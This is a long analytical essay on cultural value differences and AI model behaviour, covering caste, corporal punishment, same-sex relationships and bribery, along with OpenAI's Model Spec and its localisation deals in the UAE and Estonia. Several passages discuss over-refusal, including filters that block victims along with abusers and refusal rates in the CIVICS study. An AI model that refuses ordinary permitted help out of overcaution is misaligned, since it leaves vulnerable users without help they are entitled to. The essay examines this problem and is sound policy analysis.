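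| Honesty | An invented reason for rejecting an applicant | An advertisement that openly names the castes he will accept |
| Lawfulness | Caste discrimination that the law forbids | The same discrimination where the law permits it |

Kazeev and Phan might object to the row on competence, since they argue that bad values and bad institutions reinforce each other, and a segregated town may well end up poorer and less trusting than an integrated one. But on their account the user's goal determines which results count, and the owner's goal is a segregated block. To judge the plan by the welfare of the whole town, a model would have to put the town's interests before his and give Dalits' interests the same weight as everyone else's.

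Lawfulness looks more promising. India's constitution abolishes untouchability, and a 1989 law punishes many offences against Dalits. But that protection depends on what the law happens to be. In 2005, for example, India's Supreme Court allowed a housing society in Ahmedabad to admit only Parsis, members of a religious minority. Kazeev and Phan also use "the rule of law" to mean rules that people apply predictably, impersonally and without arbitrary power, not simply a model's compliance with local statutes.

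A segregationist state can meet that standard reasonably well. South Africa's Group Areas Act of 1950 was a public statute that set out where people of each official race could live. In practice, officials often classified people arbitrarily, and Kazeev and Phan could condemn the Act on that ground. But more consistent classification would not have made apartheid acceptable.

Their best reply would be that a rule about caste cannot be impersonal, because it depends on who a person is. But many good rules depend on facts about people. Children cannot vote, for example, and only qualified doctors can perform surgery. A caste rule differs from these because age and training are relevant to voting and surgery, while birth is irrelevant to renting a flat. This distinction relies on a principle of equality, which does not follow from predictability.

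So the four properties need an added premise. One obvious candidate is that a model should not help to do serious harm to people who have not agreed to it. Researchers can measure many harms, so this premise fits Kazeev and Phan's approach. They already rely on it when they argue against endorsing the corporal punishment of children, since they cite evidence that the punishment damages development and mental health, not that endorsing it would be inaccurate or dishonest. But harm alone may not cover a Dalit applicant who finds an equally good flat two streets away. To say what is wrong in his case, a developer also needs a premise about equality, such as that nobody has a lower standing because of their birth.

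Kazeev and Phan compare their floor to Rawls's primary goods, the things a person needs whatever their plans in life. But their floor lacks two parts of Rawls's account. He counted the social conditions for self-respect among the primary goods, and he asked how to share those goods among people he had already assumed to be free and equal.

Adding equality to the floor would not turn every difference over gender roles into a deep one. A couple could still decide that the wife will raise the children and the husband will earn the money, but a model could not treat a daughter's wishes as worth less than a son's.

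### Whether the floor is Western

Kazeev and Phan anticipate the charge that their floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment, and they accept that any defence they offer comes from within a tradition. They answer that where a standard comes from matters less than what can settle whether a model has met it. Europeans may have been the first to insist on controlled trials, but a drug that fails a trial fails for everyone. They admit that the choice to rely on external benchmarks also depends on a tradition, and add that AI researchers have already accepted this choice in practice.

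The point about origins is sound but limited, since an idea can come from one place and be true everywhere. The appeal to what AI researchers accept is much weaker, because critics are objecting to this small group deciding for everyone else. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) asks whether technical skill gives researchers the authority to define human values. She is an anthropologist, and she compares AI research today with anthropology in about 1920, when anthropologists were confident in their methods and largely unaware of how their categories affected the people they studied.

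She argues that alignment research often treats a person as a bounded individual, and a value as a preference that researchers can infer from behaviour and quantify. Many societies understand a person through relationships. In Ubuntu, an African philosophy, rights and responsibilities belong to a community whose members depend on one another. This criticism applies to the competence standard, which judges advice by the user's goal. When a woman asks about care for her father, the goal may belong to the whole family, and scoring only her satisfaction treats it as hers alone.

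Schmer-Galunder also warns against monoculture. In the eighteenth century, German foresters planted timber trees in rows and cleared the undergrowth. Production rose, but over several generations the soil degraded and the forests began to die. AI that optimises one narrow set of measures could do similar damage to ways of life that its developers never noticed. A short list of prohibitions carries less of this risk than a single target because it restricts nothing else. This is a reason to limit the floor to a few prohibitions and to be careful about what counts as competence.

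It also matters whom the minimum standard constrains, and a rule against helping with bribes would inconvenience people in Europe as well as the Middle East. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. In another survey, 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery or connections were often the easiest way to get certain public services.

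Honest dealing and predictable rules help almost any society achieve its aims, but they don't help every individual in it. Kazeev and Phan call reliance on connections a rational response to bad institutions. A graduate in Beirut whose rivals all have relatives in the ministry may lose out by competing honestly, even if Lebanon as a whole would gain from everybody doing so. Kazeev and Phan reply that a model going along with local practice would strengthen the system that traps her. That may be true, but they don't test it directly, and it doesn't address her immediate need for a job.

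Their floor does not include equality, the premise critics might most expect to be Western. B. R. Ambedkar was born into a Dalit family and chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. In a 1954 radio talk, he said that his philosophy consisted of liberty, equality and fraternity, and that it came from the Buddha rather than the French Revolution. This is the kind of agreement Taylor hoped for, in which people hold the same norm for different reasons. Ambedkar's example also shows that some of the strongest opposition to caste came from people who had lived under it. A developer that deferred to caste as "Indian values" would be taking one side in an argument among Indians.

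### Fair procedure

Perhaps developers should let a fair procedure determine the content of the floor instead of looking for it themselves. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025). They think preferences capture too little of what people value, so a model that satisfies preferences may still serve people badly. In their view, an AI assistant has a social role with its own standards of conduct, as a doctor or a librarian does. Since people hold different values, everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. The standards should benefit all sides and limit harm, even if people never agree on their underlying values.

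Kazeev and Phan object that the negotiators may hold the very values the floor should exclude, so the procedure could endorse those values. If most participants favour caste segregation, for instance, the agreed standard might permit it. A defender of negotiation can answer that an agreement counts only if everyone it affects could reasonably accept it, and Dalits could reasonably reject a rule that segregates them. This test excludes segregation only because it gives a Dalit's objection the same weight as a landlord's. Without that condition, the stronger party can hold out for better terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about moralities based on bargaining. If a few members of a society held great power over the rest, the weak may have been prudent to agree, but it is not obvious that they are obliged to keep the agreement.

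In a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, Joel Leibo and colleagues expect even less agreement. They reject the assumption that people would converge on one morality if they had enough information and time to reason. They argue that societies hold together because conventions and institutions let people live with disagreements that never end. They want developers to manage conflict rather than settle who is right, by fitting a model's behaviour to its context, letting communities customise it, continuing to revise it, and spreading authority over it among many overlapping bodies.

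The account given by Leibo and colleagues describes everyday life well, and it would keep developers from treating every difference in values as an error. But a caste order can keep the peace for centuries by silencing some people. Leibo and colleagues can point out that overlapping authorities check each other, so a national court or an international body may protect people whom their village ignores. The court still needs some standard to apply when the village objects.

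Both approaches therefore need a prior rule about whose objections count. A developer could invite parents, priests, officials and scholars to negotiate a model's rules on marriage and still leave out the fifteen-year-old. If her objection is to count as much as her father's, the developer has to decide that before the talks begin.

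## Deep differences: what to refuse and what still to answer

When a difference is classed as deep, a model must not act on one side's standard, but many requests about child marriage don't require it to. A student might ask why some families marry off their daughters at fifteen, or a girl of that age might ask whether she can refuse. A novelist might need a speech for a father who has arranged such a wedding, while a real father might want invitations written for his daughter's. The disagreement about values is the same in all four cases, but refusing every request would leave the girl without help, and fulfilling every request would help the father marry off his daughter.

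### Four kinds of request

A user may want a model to do any of four things with a disputed standard:

- explain it, including what people believe, why they believe it and what they do about it
- advise someone who holds it, or who lives among people who do, on a decision of their own
- write in its voice, as in a sermon, a campaign speech or a character's lines
- act on it against another person, by helping to apply it to somebody who has not agreed to it

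The purpose of an answer matters more than its form. Writing a letter that reports a neighbour to the police is an act against the neighbour, even though the letter is only text. Likewise, a father who asks for advice on getting round the legal age of marriage wants help to act against his daughter.

### Why the case for refusal grows

Many kinds of people may want an explanation of why families marry off daughters during a drought, including social workers, voters and girls in such families. A father who has already decided to marry off his daughter gains little from it. Advice goes to one person, who still has to decide what to do. A sermon written by the model can reach a whole congregation that never spoke to the model and does not know it wrote the text. When the model helps apply the standard to somebody, that person suffers the consequences, often without anyone making another decision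 first.

Mistakes about the user also become more harmful in the same order. A model cannot check who is typing. If a bully poses as a student and the model explains why a community shuns gay people, he learns what the community could have told him. If he poses as a worried relative and the model writes him a letter to the police, someone may go to prison.

The order is only a rough guide. A villain's speech in a novel comes later in the list than advice on hitting a child without leaving a mark, but it does less damage. A developer therefore also has to look at the features of the request.

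The most important consideration is who bears the burden. An adult who fasts for religious reasons chooses to go hungry, but a child whose parents make her fast has not chosen it, and she cannot move out or hire a lawyer. Adults can also bear the burden of someone else's standard without consenting to it, like a job applicant who loses out to a minister's nephew and never finds out why. Harm that nobody can undo, such as a family exposing a gay son to the police, also calls for more caution than a sermon that a critic can answer the following week.

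Tools increase the potential harm further. When a model can only write answers, a person reads them and may reconsider the plan before acting. A model that can send emails, search files and make payments removes that pause, and it can do the same thing to a thousand people.

If a developer's floor forbids hitting children, persecuting same-sex couples and buying official decisions, the model can still answer many questions about each.

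### Physical punishment of children

According to UNICEF's *Violent discipline* (2026), caregivers regularly use violent discipline, which includes shouting and name-calling, on 1.6 billion children, or two in three worldwide. They physically punish about 1.2 billion of these children. But only slightly more than one in four mothers and primary caregivers think physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. The totals are partly extrapolated. According to UNICEF's *Data Brief on Violence against Children at Home* (2025), the surveys come from 102 countries with 52 per cent of the world's children, and they cover only 18 per cent of children in Central and Southern Asia.

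Corporal punishment of children persists in rich countries too. In Europe and Central Asia, caregivers physically punish nearly one in three children aged 1 to 14, according to a summary of UNICEF's *Every right counts*. *Corporal Punishment in U.S. Public Schools* (Samarah, Schelbe and Klika, 2026) found that 18 American states still allow it in public schools. End Corporal Punishment, a campaign that tracks the law, counts 70 countries that ban it everywhere, including at home, but they contain only 15 per cent of the world's children. Kenya and Tunisia passed full bans in 2010, before France (2019) and Switzerland (2025). Singapore is one of 15 countries with no full ban in any setting.

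The World Health Organization fact sheet *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) reports that physical punishment increases behavioural problems over time and has no positive outcomes. End Corporal Punishment's *WHO publishes first report on corporal punishment* reports that in 49 low- and middle-income countries, physically punished children were 24 per cent less likely to be developmentally on track. That comparison alone does not show how much of the gap the punishment caused, because stress at home could both slow a child's development and make parents hit more. Still, there is very little evidence that a slap will improve a child's behaviour, and a model should tell this to a parent who believes it will.

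A student who asks why parents hit their children should get a full answer. UNICEF mentions as reasons anger, frustration, and not knowing the damage it does or the alternatives. It also notes that many people do not regard such discipline as violence. The model should also present the religious and traditional arguments in a form that parents who believe them would recognise.

A model can probably do the most good by giving advice. A mother who is thinking of smacking her son needs other ways to handle him. A twelve-year-old whose father beats him needs to know which adult or helpline he can turn to, and that the beatings are not his fault. A woman who asks how to keep her husband calm around the children may be in danger herself. UNICEF reports that in Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, children in homes with partner violence were significantly more likely to suffer every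 type of violent discipline.

Some fathers will reply that they intend to smack the child whatever the model says. The model should then warn them never to shake a child, strike the head or use an object. The warning matters because WHO's *New report demonstrates that corporal punishment harms children’s health* (2025) found that 17 per cent of recently punished children, across 58 countries, had suffered the most severe forms, such as blows to the head or repeated hard blows. The warning sets a limit on the harm without telling the father how to punish. If he asks how to avoid leaving bruises, the model should refuse, since a bruise may be the only thing that leads a teacher to ask questions.

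Writing in the voice of people who favour smacking is often harmless. A model can draft a debate speech for a politician who thinks the state should keep out of family discipline, because adults on the other side will answer it. It should not write a leaflet promising parents that using the belt will make their children behave better, which is false. Writing a bedtime story to convince a particular boy that he deserves his beatings is worse, and amounts to acting against him.

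A model would be acting on the standard if it recommended a cane, drew up a timetable of punishments or, for a school in one of those 18 states, went through pupils' records to decide who should be paddled. The last may be legal, but the model should still decline and offer the school a discipline plan that doesn't involve paddling.

### Same-sex relationships

Stewart (2026), in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*, counts 65 countries that criminalise homosexuality as of 18 November 2026. ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations, gave the same total in *Pride Month* in May, but the list of countries has since changed. Niger introduced a ban in June, and a court struck down Trinidad and Tobago's in November. The total was above 90 at the start of the 2000s and had fallen to 63 before a run of new laws in West Africa. GCN's *Number of countries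 criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time* adds that seven states prescribe the death penalty and that the law in five more is uncertain.

Public opinion is often hostile as well. Kazeev and Phan cite the 2018–19 Arab Barometer, in which acceptance of homosexuality ranged from 5 to 26 per cent across the Middle Eastern and North African countries surveyed. Hostility also exists in other regions and in richer countries. Singapore kept its ban until 2022, and ILGA World reports that Hungary has banned Pride marches.

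The Trinidadian case shows how hard it can be to say which standard is the local one, because a model asked to follow "Trinidadian values" would have had to choose between Trinidadians who disagreed about a ban on gay sex. According to ETV Bharat's *Top UK Appeals Court Rules Gay Sex Not A Crime* (2026), the ban dated from British rule, and a British court, which is still the country's highest court of appeal, struck it down. But Jason Jones, who brought the case, is from Trinidad, and a Trinidadian judge had agreed with him in 2018. His opponents included the government, the evangelical churches and the largest Hindu organisation.

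A good explanation would set out both those opponents' reasons and Jones's accurately and without mockery. It would also cover the law, which is sometimes the most urgent part. For example, a gay man in Niger needs to know that the country's law changed on 11 June 2026.

Suppose this man wants to hold a small private ceremony with his partner. Associated Press' *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026) reports that the code punishes same-sex acts with five to ten years in prison and a fine. The same penalty applies to the officiant, witnesses and organisers of a same-sex wedding. A model should tell him this at once. His friends can accept the risk only if they know about it, so he should speak to each of them in person before making any plans. The model should advise against group chats and photographs, and mention the option of marrying in a country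 where same-sex marriage is legal. It should not book a hall or email invitations on its own initiative, because the police could use the guest list as evidence.

He may also want to know what to say when relatives ask why he is still single. He could say "I'm concentrating on my work", which doesn't reveal his relationship and may well be true. If the police question him, a true answer could send him to prison, and a developer has to decide whether its honesty rule stops a model from helping him conceal his relationship. In the earlier cancer case, the family wanted to hide the truth about a woman's own body from her. The police have no claim like hers to know whom he loves. A model can at least help him find a lawyer and explain that he may be able to stay silent.

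People who hold the hostile standard need advice too. Suppose a mother whose son has told her he is gay believes he is sinning and asks what to say to him. A model can help her tell him that she loves him, and it can urge her not to tell relatives without his agreement. Neither requires her to give up her religion. If she asks about a cure, the model should say that same-sex attraction is not an illness and that attempts to remove it do not work and can do harm.

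A model can write a believer a sermon calling for celibacy or a speech against same-sex marriage, provided it would do the same for the other side. It should leave out false claims, such as that gay people are a danger to children. Requests connected with the criminal law are harder. A lawyer for the Trinidadian government might have wanted help arguing that judges had no power to change the old law. A model could reasonably help, even though a win would have kept the ban, because the argument concerned the constitution and the court would hear a reply. A sermon urging a congregation in Niamey to report its gay members counts as an act against other people, because it could lead to arrests within days.

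Other requests leave less doubt, and a model should refuse them in every country, whatever the local majority thinks. For example, an employer might ask a model with access to staff email to find out who is gay. A man might ask for a letter denouncing his brother. Parents might ask for a false story about a holiday to get their daughter onto a plane to a "treatment" camp.

### Bribes and personal connections

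The Arabic word *wasta* means using personal connections to get something done. People in several Arab countries told the World Values Survey that it is common, but this does not show that they approve of it. Another question in the survey, also cited by Kazeev and Phan, comes closer to measuring approval. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable. In a 2019 study by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, 54 per cent of people in Lebanon, 39 per cent in Palestine and 25 per cent in Jordan had used connections to obtain public services, though some of them presumably wished they didn't have to.

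Many Europeans take a similar view of their own countries. In the 2023 Eurobarometer, 53 per cent agreed that political connections were the only way to succeed in business.

Any sensible minimum standard would allow many uses of personal connections. A graduate in Amman who asks her uncle whether his firm is hiring is doing what a graduate in London would call networking, and a model that helped one and lectured the other would be applying a double standard. Using a connection becomes a problem when it replaces a rule that someone is supposed to follow. The uncle may tell her about a vacancy, but if he sits on a ministry's hiring panel, he may not throw out the other applications.

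Newcomers to a country often need an explanation of how bribery works there. Someone who knows the official fee for a licence, and that clerks tend to ask for more, can more easily refuse to pay the extra.

The same graduate may want advice about a ministry that seems to hire only relatives of its staff. A model can help her prepare for the entrance exam, ask relatives for introductions and look for employers that advertise their jobs. It should be frank about her chances, because optimism would waste her time.

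In a worse case, a man's father needs emergency surgery and a hospital clerk demands cash before he will call the surgeon. Kazeev and Phan do not want AI systems to facilitate bribes, and a strict reading of that rule would prevent a model from telling the son to pay. But they explain the rule by pointing to lawbreaking that benefits the lawbreaker and harms others, such as fraud and intimidation. That describes the clerk much better than the son. The model should tell the son to get his father treated, paying if nothing else works, and to ask for a receipt and complain once his father is safe. The answer changes if he offers money to move his father ahead of sicker patients, because the delay would harm their health.

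Writing in the voice of people who defend bribery raises few problems. A model can write a comic monologue for a customs officer, or an essay arguing that family connections protect people the state neglects. A glowing reference from an employer the applicant never worked for is more problematic, because it is meant to deceive whoever reads it.

The model should refuse to help with the bribe itself, so it should not draft a tactful offer to an inspector or an invoice for consultancy that nobody provided. The risk is greatest with an agent, a model that carries out a task in a series of steps on its own. An agent with access to a company's bank account might be told to get a building permit by Friday and find halfway through that the official wants a "processing gift". It should stop there and report to the user. Otherwise it could pay the bribe before anyone had decided to.

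### Where the grounds for a floor disagree

The minimum standard assumed here forbids bribery, hitting children and persecuting same-sex couples, but not every possible justification for a minimum standard supports this one.

| Ground | Physical punishment of children | Same-sex relationships | Bribes and connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong's limits on any adequate morality | Against cruelty that damages a child's development; unclear on a light smack | Against persecution, but not against disapproval | Allows favours between relatives; unclear on bribes |
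| Human rights | Against | Protects the couple, though many states dispute this | Against, where others lose equal access to public services |
| Convergence of laws and religions | No verdict | No verdict | Against bribes; no verdict on connections |
| Rules of cooperation found in many societies | Deference to superiors may count in favour | No verdict | Helping relatives counts in favour; fair division counts against |
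| Accuracy | Against claiming that it improves behaviour | Against calling attraction an illness | No verdict |
| Competence | Against, if the parent wants better behaviour | For advice that keeps the couple safe | May favour a bribe that gets the user a permit |
| Honesty | No verdict | No verdict on the relationship | Against false invoices and references |
| Lawfulness | Permits it at home in most countries | Against the couple in 65 countries | Against bribes; permits many uses of connections |
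| No serious harm to people who have not agreed | Against | Protects the couple | Against, where someone else loses a job or treatment |
| Equality | Against, since adults have legal protection from assault | Protects the couple | Against |
| Fair procedure | Depends on whether children's objections count | Depends on whether gay people's objections count | Depends on whether people without connections have a say |

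Lawfulness is an inconsistent test of what a model should refuse. Kenya forbids all physical punishment of children but criminalises same-sex relations, so a model that simply followed the law there would protect children but not same-sex couples. It would do the reverse in Singapore, which legalised same-sex relations in 2022 but has not fully banned hitting children in any setting.

Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that officials apply rules predictably and impersonally. That does not help the man in Niger either, since his government could enforce the new code consistently. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust statutes as a separate problem, but their solution deals mainly with laws that force a model to make false statements or leave things out.

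Their explanation of why lawbreaking matters is more useful. A person who pays a bribe usually harms other people, while two consenting adults who live together do not. A developer could therefore make harm the main test and have its model refuse to help users break the law only when doing so would harm others. In other cases, the model would warn the user about the legal danger.

One objection is that a foreign company would then decide which of a country's laws deserve respect. That is true to some extent, and tax evaders also tend to think the laws they break are unjust. The test of whether breaking a law harms others handles tax evasion reasonably well, because other people have to make up the missing money. It works less well when lawmakers claim a diffuse harm, such as damage to public morals, since nearly anything could count. A developer can limit this problem by checking whether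 an identifiable person is worse off, excluding the adults who consented and anyone who is merely offended.

Whether a developer judges requests by human rights, harm or equality, it will reach broadly the same conclusions on the clearest cases: beating a child, informing on a same-sex couple, and buying a job that someone else should have had. It can refuse to help with those with some confidence. The three standards lead to different conclusions about a light smack, a sermon against same-sex marriage or an uncle's introduction to an employer, so the response in these cases should depend more on the kind of request.

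### What a refusal costs

Victims and perpetrators use many of the same words, so a filter that blocks messages about beating a child blocks the father who wants to do it, the father who wants to stop, and the child being beaten. The child and the father who wants to stop lose the most from being refused.

UNICEF reports that more than 90 per cent of parents in Europe and Central Asia consider physical punishment and psychological aggression unnecessary, but many use them anyway, often because they cannot control their own emotions and do not know the long-term damage. These parents need practical advice, such as what to do when two children are screaming at six in the evening, rather than a defence of a model's values. WHO recommends this kind of support because legal bans do not always reduce physical punishment quickly. A model that refuses to discuss smacking withholds that support and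 leaves parents with the method they already know.

The gay man in Niger loses something more urgent. If the model turns him away, he may ask an acquaintance or a stranger online, and either could report him. Many older web pages will also tell him, correctly for their date, that Niger has no law against homosexuality. A model trained on those pages could make the same mistake, so it should look up the current law before it reassures anyone. (Some governments also restrict what a local version of a model may write about such couples, which would leave him with even fewer places to ask.)

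Refusals can also depend on factors unrelated to danger. For *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) collected 699 statements in five languages on LGBTQI rights, immigration and other contested subjects, mostly from governments, news agencies and civil rights groups. They then tested how open-weight models, which anyone can download, responded to the statements. Refusals varied from model to model and were more frequent when the statement was in English or in translation. These models are old, and the researchers did not test requests for practical help, so the results do not show how often a current model would fail the man in Niger. The results do give developers a reason to test the same request in several languages.

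Answering also has risks. Some abusers will read the explanation, and a few will lie to get the advice. These risks are a good reason to be strict about acting against other people, where a lie can do the most damage, but a weak reason to withhold advice on handling a six-year-old, which an abusive parent could hardly misuse.

Imagine a mother whose six-year-old son keeps hitting his little sister. Her own mother says that one good slap would settle it, and she asks how hard she can smack him without hurting him. A model could answer:

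> I wouldn't smack him, and I can't give you a safe amount of force. Children who get hit tend to become more aggressive, and he'd be learning that you hit people when you're angry. But he does have to stop hurting his sister, so this week, when he hits her, I'd get between them and say, "I won't let you hit her." I'd comfort her first, then take away whatever they were fighting over until after dinner, and do the same every time, even when tired. Once he's calm, you could ask what he wanted and practise a way of asking for it. If the fights usually start at the same time of day, you could give him a job to do with you just before then. I'd also tell him when I saw him being gentle with her. If you feel you're about to lose your temper, you could take his sister with you into another room for a minute. You can tell your mother that you're being strict with him, because you are. If he injures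 his sister or things haven't improved in a few weeks, I'd talk to his teacher or doctor. When does it usually happen, and what have you tried so far?

The model opens by declining the one thing she asked for, gives its reason in the next sentence, and spends the rest of the answer on her actual problem. It does not call her a bad mother or say her own mother was cruel. Most of its suggestions are versions of the non-violent methods that UNICEF asks about in its surveys: explaining, taking away a privilege and giving the child something else to do.

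The model would give her the same answer whether she wrote from Nashville or Nairobi, except that in Nairobi it might add that the law forbids parents from hitting their children, since she may not know that.

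## Local culture, local law and government demands

A mother in Nairobi must obey Kenya's ban on hitting children, but the ban is poor evidence of what her neighbours think about smacking. What people in a country value, what its law requires and what its government wants said can all differ. A developer that promises to respect "local norms" has to decide which of these it means, because each should affect a model's answers differently.

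### Headscarves in Iran

Iranian law has required women to cover their hair in public since the 1980s. In 2018, a research centre in the president's office published a survey in which about half of Iranians considered the headscarf a private matter that the state should stay out of. Protests spread across the country in September 2022 after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei claimed that the United States and Israel had planned the protests.

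Suppose a woman in Tehran asks a model what to wear to an outdoor concert. The survey cannot show whether she wants to cover her hair, so the model should go by what she tells it. It should mention the law and the penalty, since she may be risking a fine or arrest, but it should not present the headscarf as good manners. Khamenei's claim is irrelevant to her question, but if she later asks why people protested, the model should report it as his claim and present the evidence alongside it.

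A law can also limit what a developer may publish in a country, and the developer then has to decide whether to comply. An informal request from a ministry is not a law, although a government that controls its parliament can soon make it one. Some laws make the official account of events a legal standard. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, a 2021 law on online rumours sets a minimum of one year in prison for offences that include spreading reports that contradict official announcements.

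### What OpenAI promises, and to whom

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) opens with two sets of commitments. The first, the red-line principles, covers every deployment of its models. Nobody may use them for severe harms such as torture, forced labour, child abuse, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI also rules out using them for manipulation or targeted or large-scale exclusion, or to undermine human autonomy or civic participation, and it commits to protecting users' privacy.

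These principles appeal to human rights, which states agree on more than their citizens do. They would stop an employer in any country from using a model to find out which employees are gay, and probably stop a landlord from using one to screen out Dalits. They are less clear about propaganda. A chatbot that praises a ruling family and never mentions its critics might count as manipulation or as an organisation's choice of tone.

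The second set of promises covers only the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI set them out in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a statement on localisation published on 6 February. OpenAI may adapt the wording and tone of answers to a country, but it says it will not change "the substance or balance of facts". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it will state in the answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

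| Commitment | ChatGPT for the public | Versions run by an organisation, and products built on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Red-line principles | Binding | Binding |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Promised | Encouraged |
| Localisation does not override binding rules, including objectivity | Promised, except for legal compliance | Encouraged |
| Openness about significant changes to the model's behaviour | Promised | Encouraged |

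OpenAI says it leaves the right-hand column so loose because it trusts that businesses which restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors, and because anyone can use the consumer product for a transparent experience. Neither reason applies well when the organisation is a government. Civil servants cannot switch to a competing ministry, and pupils generally use whatever their school provides. The consumer product is also a weaker safeguard where the law restricts it too.

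The Spec's promise about localisation includes a bracketed exception for legal compliance. The February statement omits that exception from its matching promise and instead deals with legal restrictions through disclosure. Together, the two documents mean that OpenAI can remove facts from an answer in consumer ChatGPT to comply with a law, but will tell the user when it does.

Neither document attaches the exception to the promise of safety-critical information. That matters to the gay man in Niger, who needs to know that his friends could go to prison for witnessing his wedding. A ban on "promoting" homosexuality might be worded broadly enough to cover that warning. OpenAI's promise suggests that he should get the warning anyway, but the Spec's highest-ranking rules direct the model to avoid violating laws, so a cautious developer could conclude that he should not.

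### What changed in 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec twice more after the localisation statement. The 18 August update, as summarised in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), covered teenagers, questions with false premises and the limits of what models can do, but not localisation.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that in the update of 29 October, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, because the best style depends on a user's language, culture and personal preferences, and added a principle about following relevant social norms. Objectivity remains a firmer default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

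This fits the sorting of differences fairly well. Style is mostly neutral, and the model can adjust it without being asked. The model needs an explicit request before it slants contested facts. The principle about social norms is harder to apply because neighbours often disagree about which norms are relevant, as women in Tehran experience.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the red lines were unchanged from the old version. He quotes a new example in which a user who once described himself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of federal agencies. A good answer gives both the supporters' and the critics' views of the decision, while a bad one silently adopts the slant a Democrat might prefer. The same reasoning applies to nationality, so a model should not adopt the Emirati government's view of a war because a user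 has mentioned that he is a proud Emirati.

Mowshowitz also found that the new text puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" in its explanation of the top-ranking rules' purpose. He considers this a change for the worse. The 2025 text already listed breaking laws, so the change may make little practical difference. Still, top-ranking rules override the default of objectivity, so if obeying local law counts as one of them, a legislature can change what the model tells people.

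### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

On the day OpenAI published its localisation statement, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was building a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI's partner, G42, is an Abu Dhabi AI group chaired by the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. People familiar with the project told Semafor that the new version would take account of the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use.

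Making the chatbot fluent in Emirati Arabic is uncontroversial because it disadvantages no one. The evidence about politics is thin. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but this does not show that OpenAI agreed to it.

If OpenAI did agree, its published rules might not have prevented it. A version for government employees is not a direct-to-consumer product, so the promise about the substance and balance of facts would not cover it, and OpenAI would not need the exception for legal compliance. Only the red lines would certainly apply. They would forbid using the model to identify dissidents for arrest, but they much less clearly forbid a flattering account of the royal family.

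The public in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, limited only where Emirati law prohibits content. Albergotti describes a hypothetical country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where users who ask about gay rights get a message that their request violates the law. Telling users about a restriction is much better than silently omitting content, but that wording would be a mistake. Asking about gay rights may be legal even where promoting LGBTQ+ content is banned, and a message that accuses users of a crime could scare them away from asking for help. Better wording would be that the law restricts the model's answer.

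In August 2026, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توفر حلول «استضافة الاستدلال» في الإمارات*, OpenAI began letting eligible businesses, public bodies and schools process their requests entirely on computers in the United Arab Emirates. Previously, only the United States and Europe had this option. Local processing gives customers more control over their data, but it does not change the model's answers about politics.

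In November, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Абу-Даби подписал с OpenAI четыре соглашения о переводе госуправления на ИИ* (2026) that Emirati organisations had signed four agreements with OpenAI. The main project translates some of Abu Dhabi's regulations into a form that software can apply. A pilot at the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority checks food import applications and links each finding to a specific requirement, while officials remain responsible for the decision. A separate five-year contract between OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, covers the use of OpenAI's models in the public sector, business and education.

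Local law should decide the answer in the food pilot, because an importer needs to satisfy only Abu Dhabi's rules. The link to a specific requirement also lets the importer challenge a mistake. The contract's reference to education raises more doubts. Neither announcement describes a political line, but the consumer promises would not cover a school's version of ChatGPT, just as they would not cover a ministry's. The global version probably matters more for most people. Nearly 80 per cent of UAE residents aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT weekly, according to OpenAI's policy lead for the region in Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* (2026).

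### Estonian schools

OpenAI's other published example looks much less worrying. The company is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. Following a syllabus is sensible localisation, since a pupil revising for an Estonian exam needs to study the topics it covers.

But this version is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to schools and universities, so the consumer promises appear to be optional here too. History lessons in Estonia touch on a dispute that divides families, though the country is a democracy with a free press and its pupils can check what they read. Estonians generally regard 1940 as the start of a Soviet occupation. Some members of the country's large Russian-speaking minority grew up with the Soviet account, in which Estonia joined the Soviet Union voluntarily.

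A model localised for Estonian schools could explain why Estonian and Russian speakers remember 1940 differently, and spend more time on the subject than a model for Portuguese schools would. It should give pupils the same facts in both languages, and the same facts it would give in Lisbon or Moscow.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published the current version of the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI relies mainly on rules of action, while Anthropic puts more weight on character and virtue. On cultural differences, Anthropic therefore describes the attitude it wants and leaves more of the application to the model's judgment.

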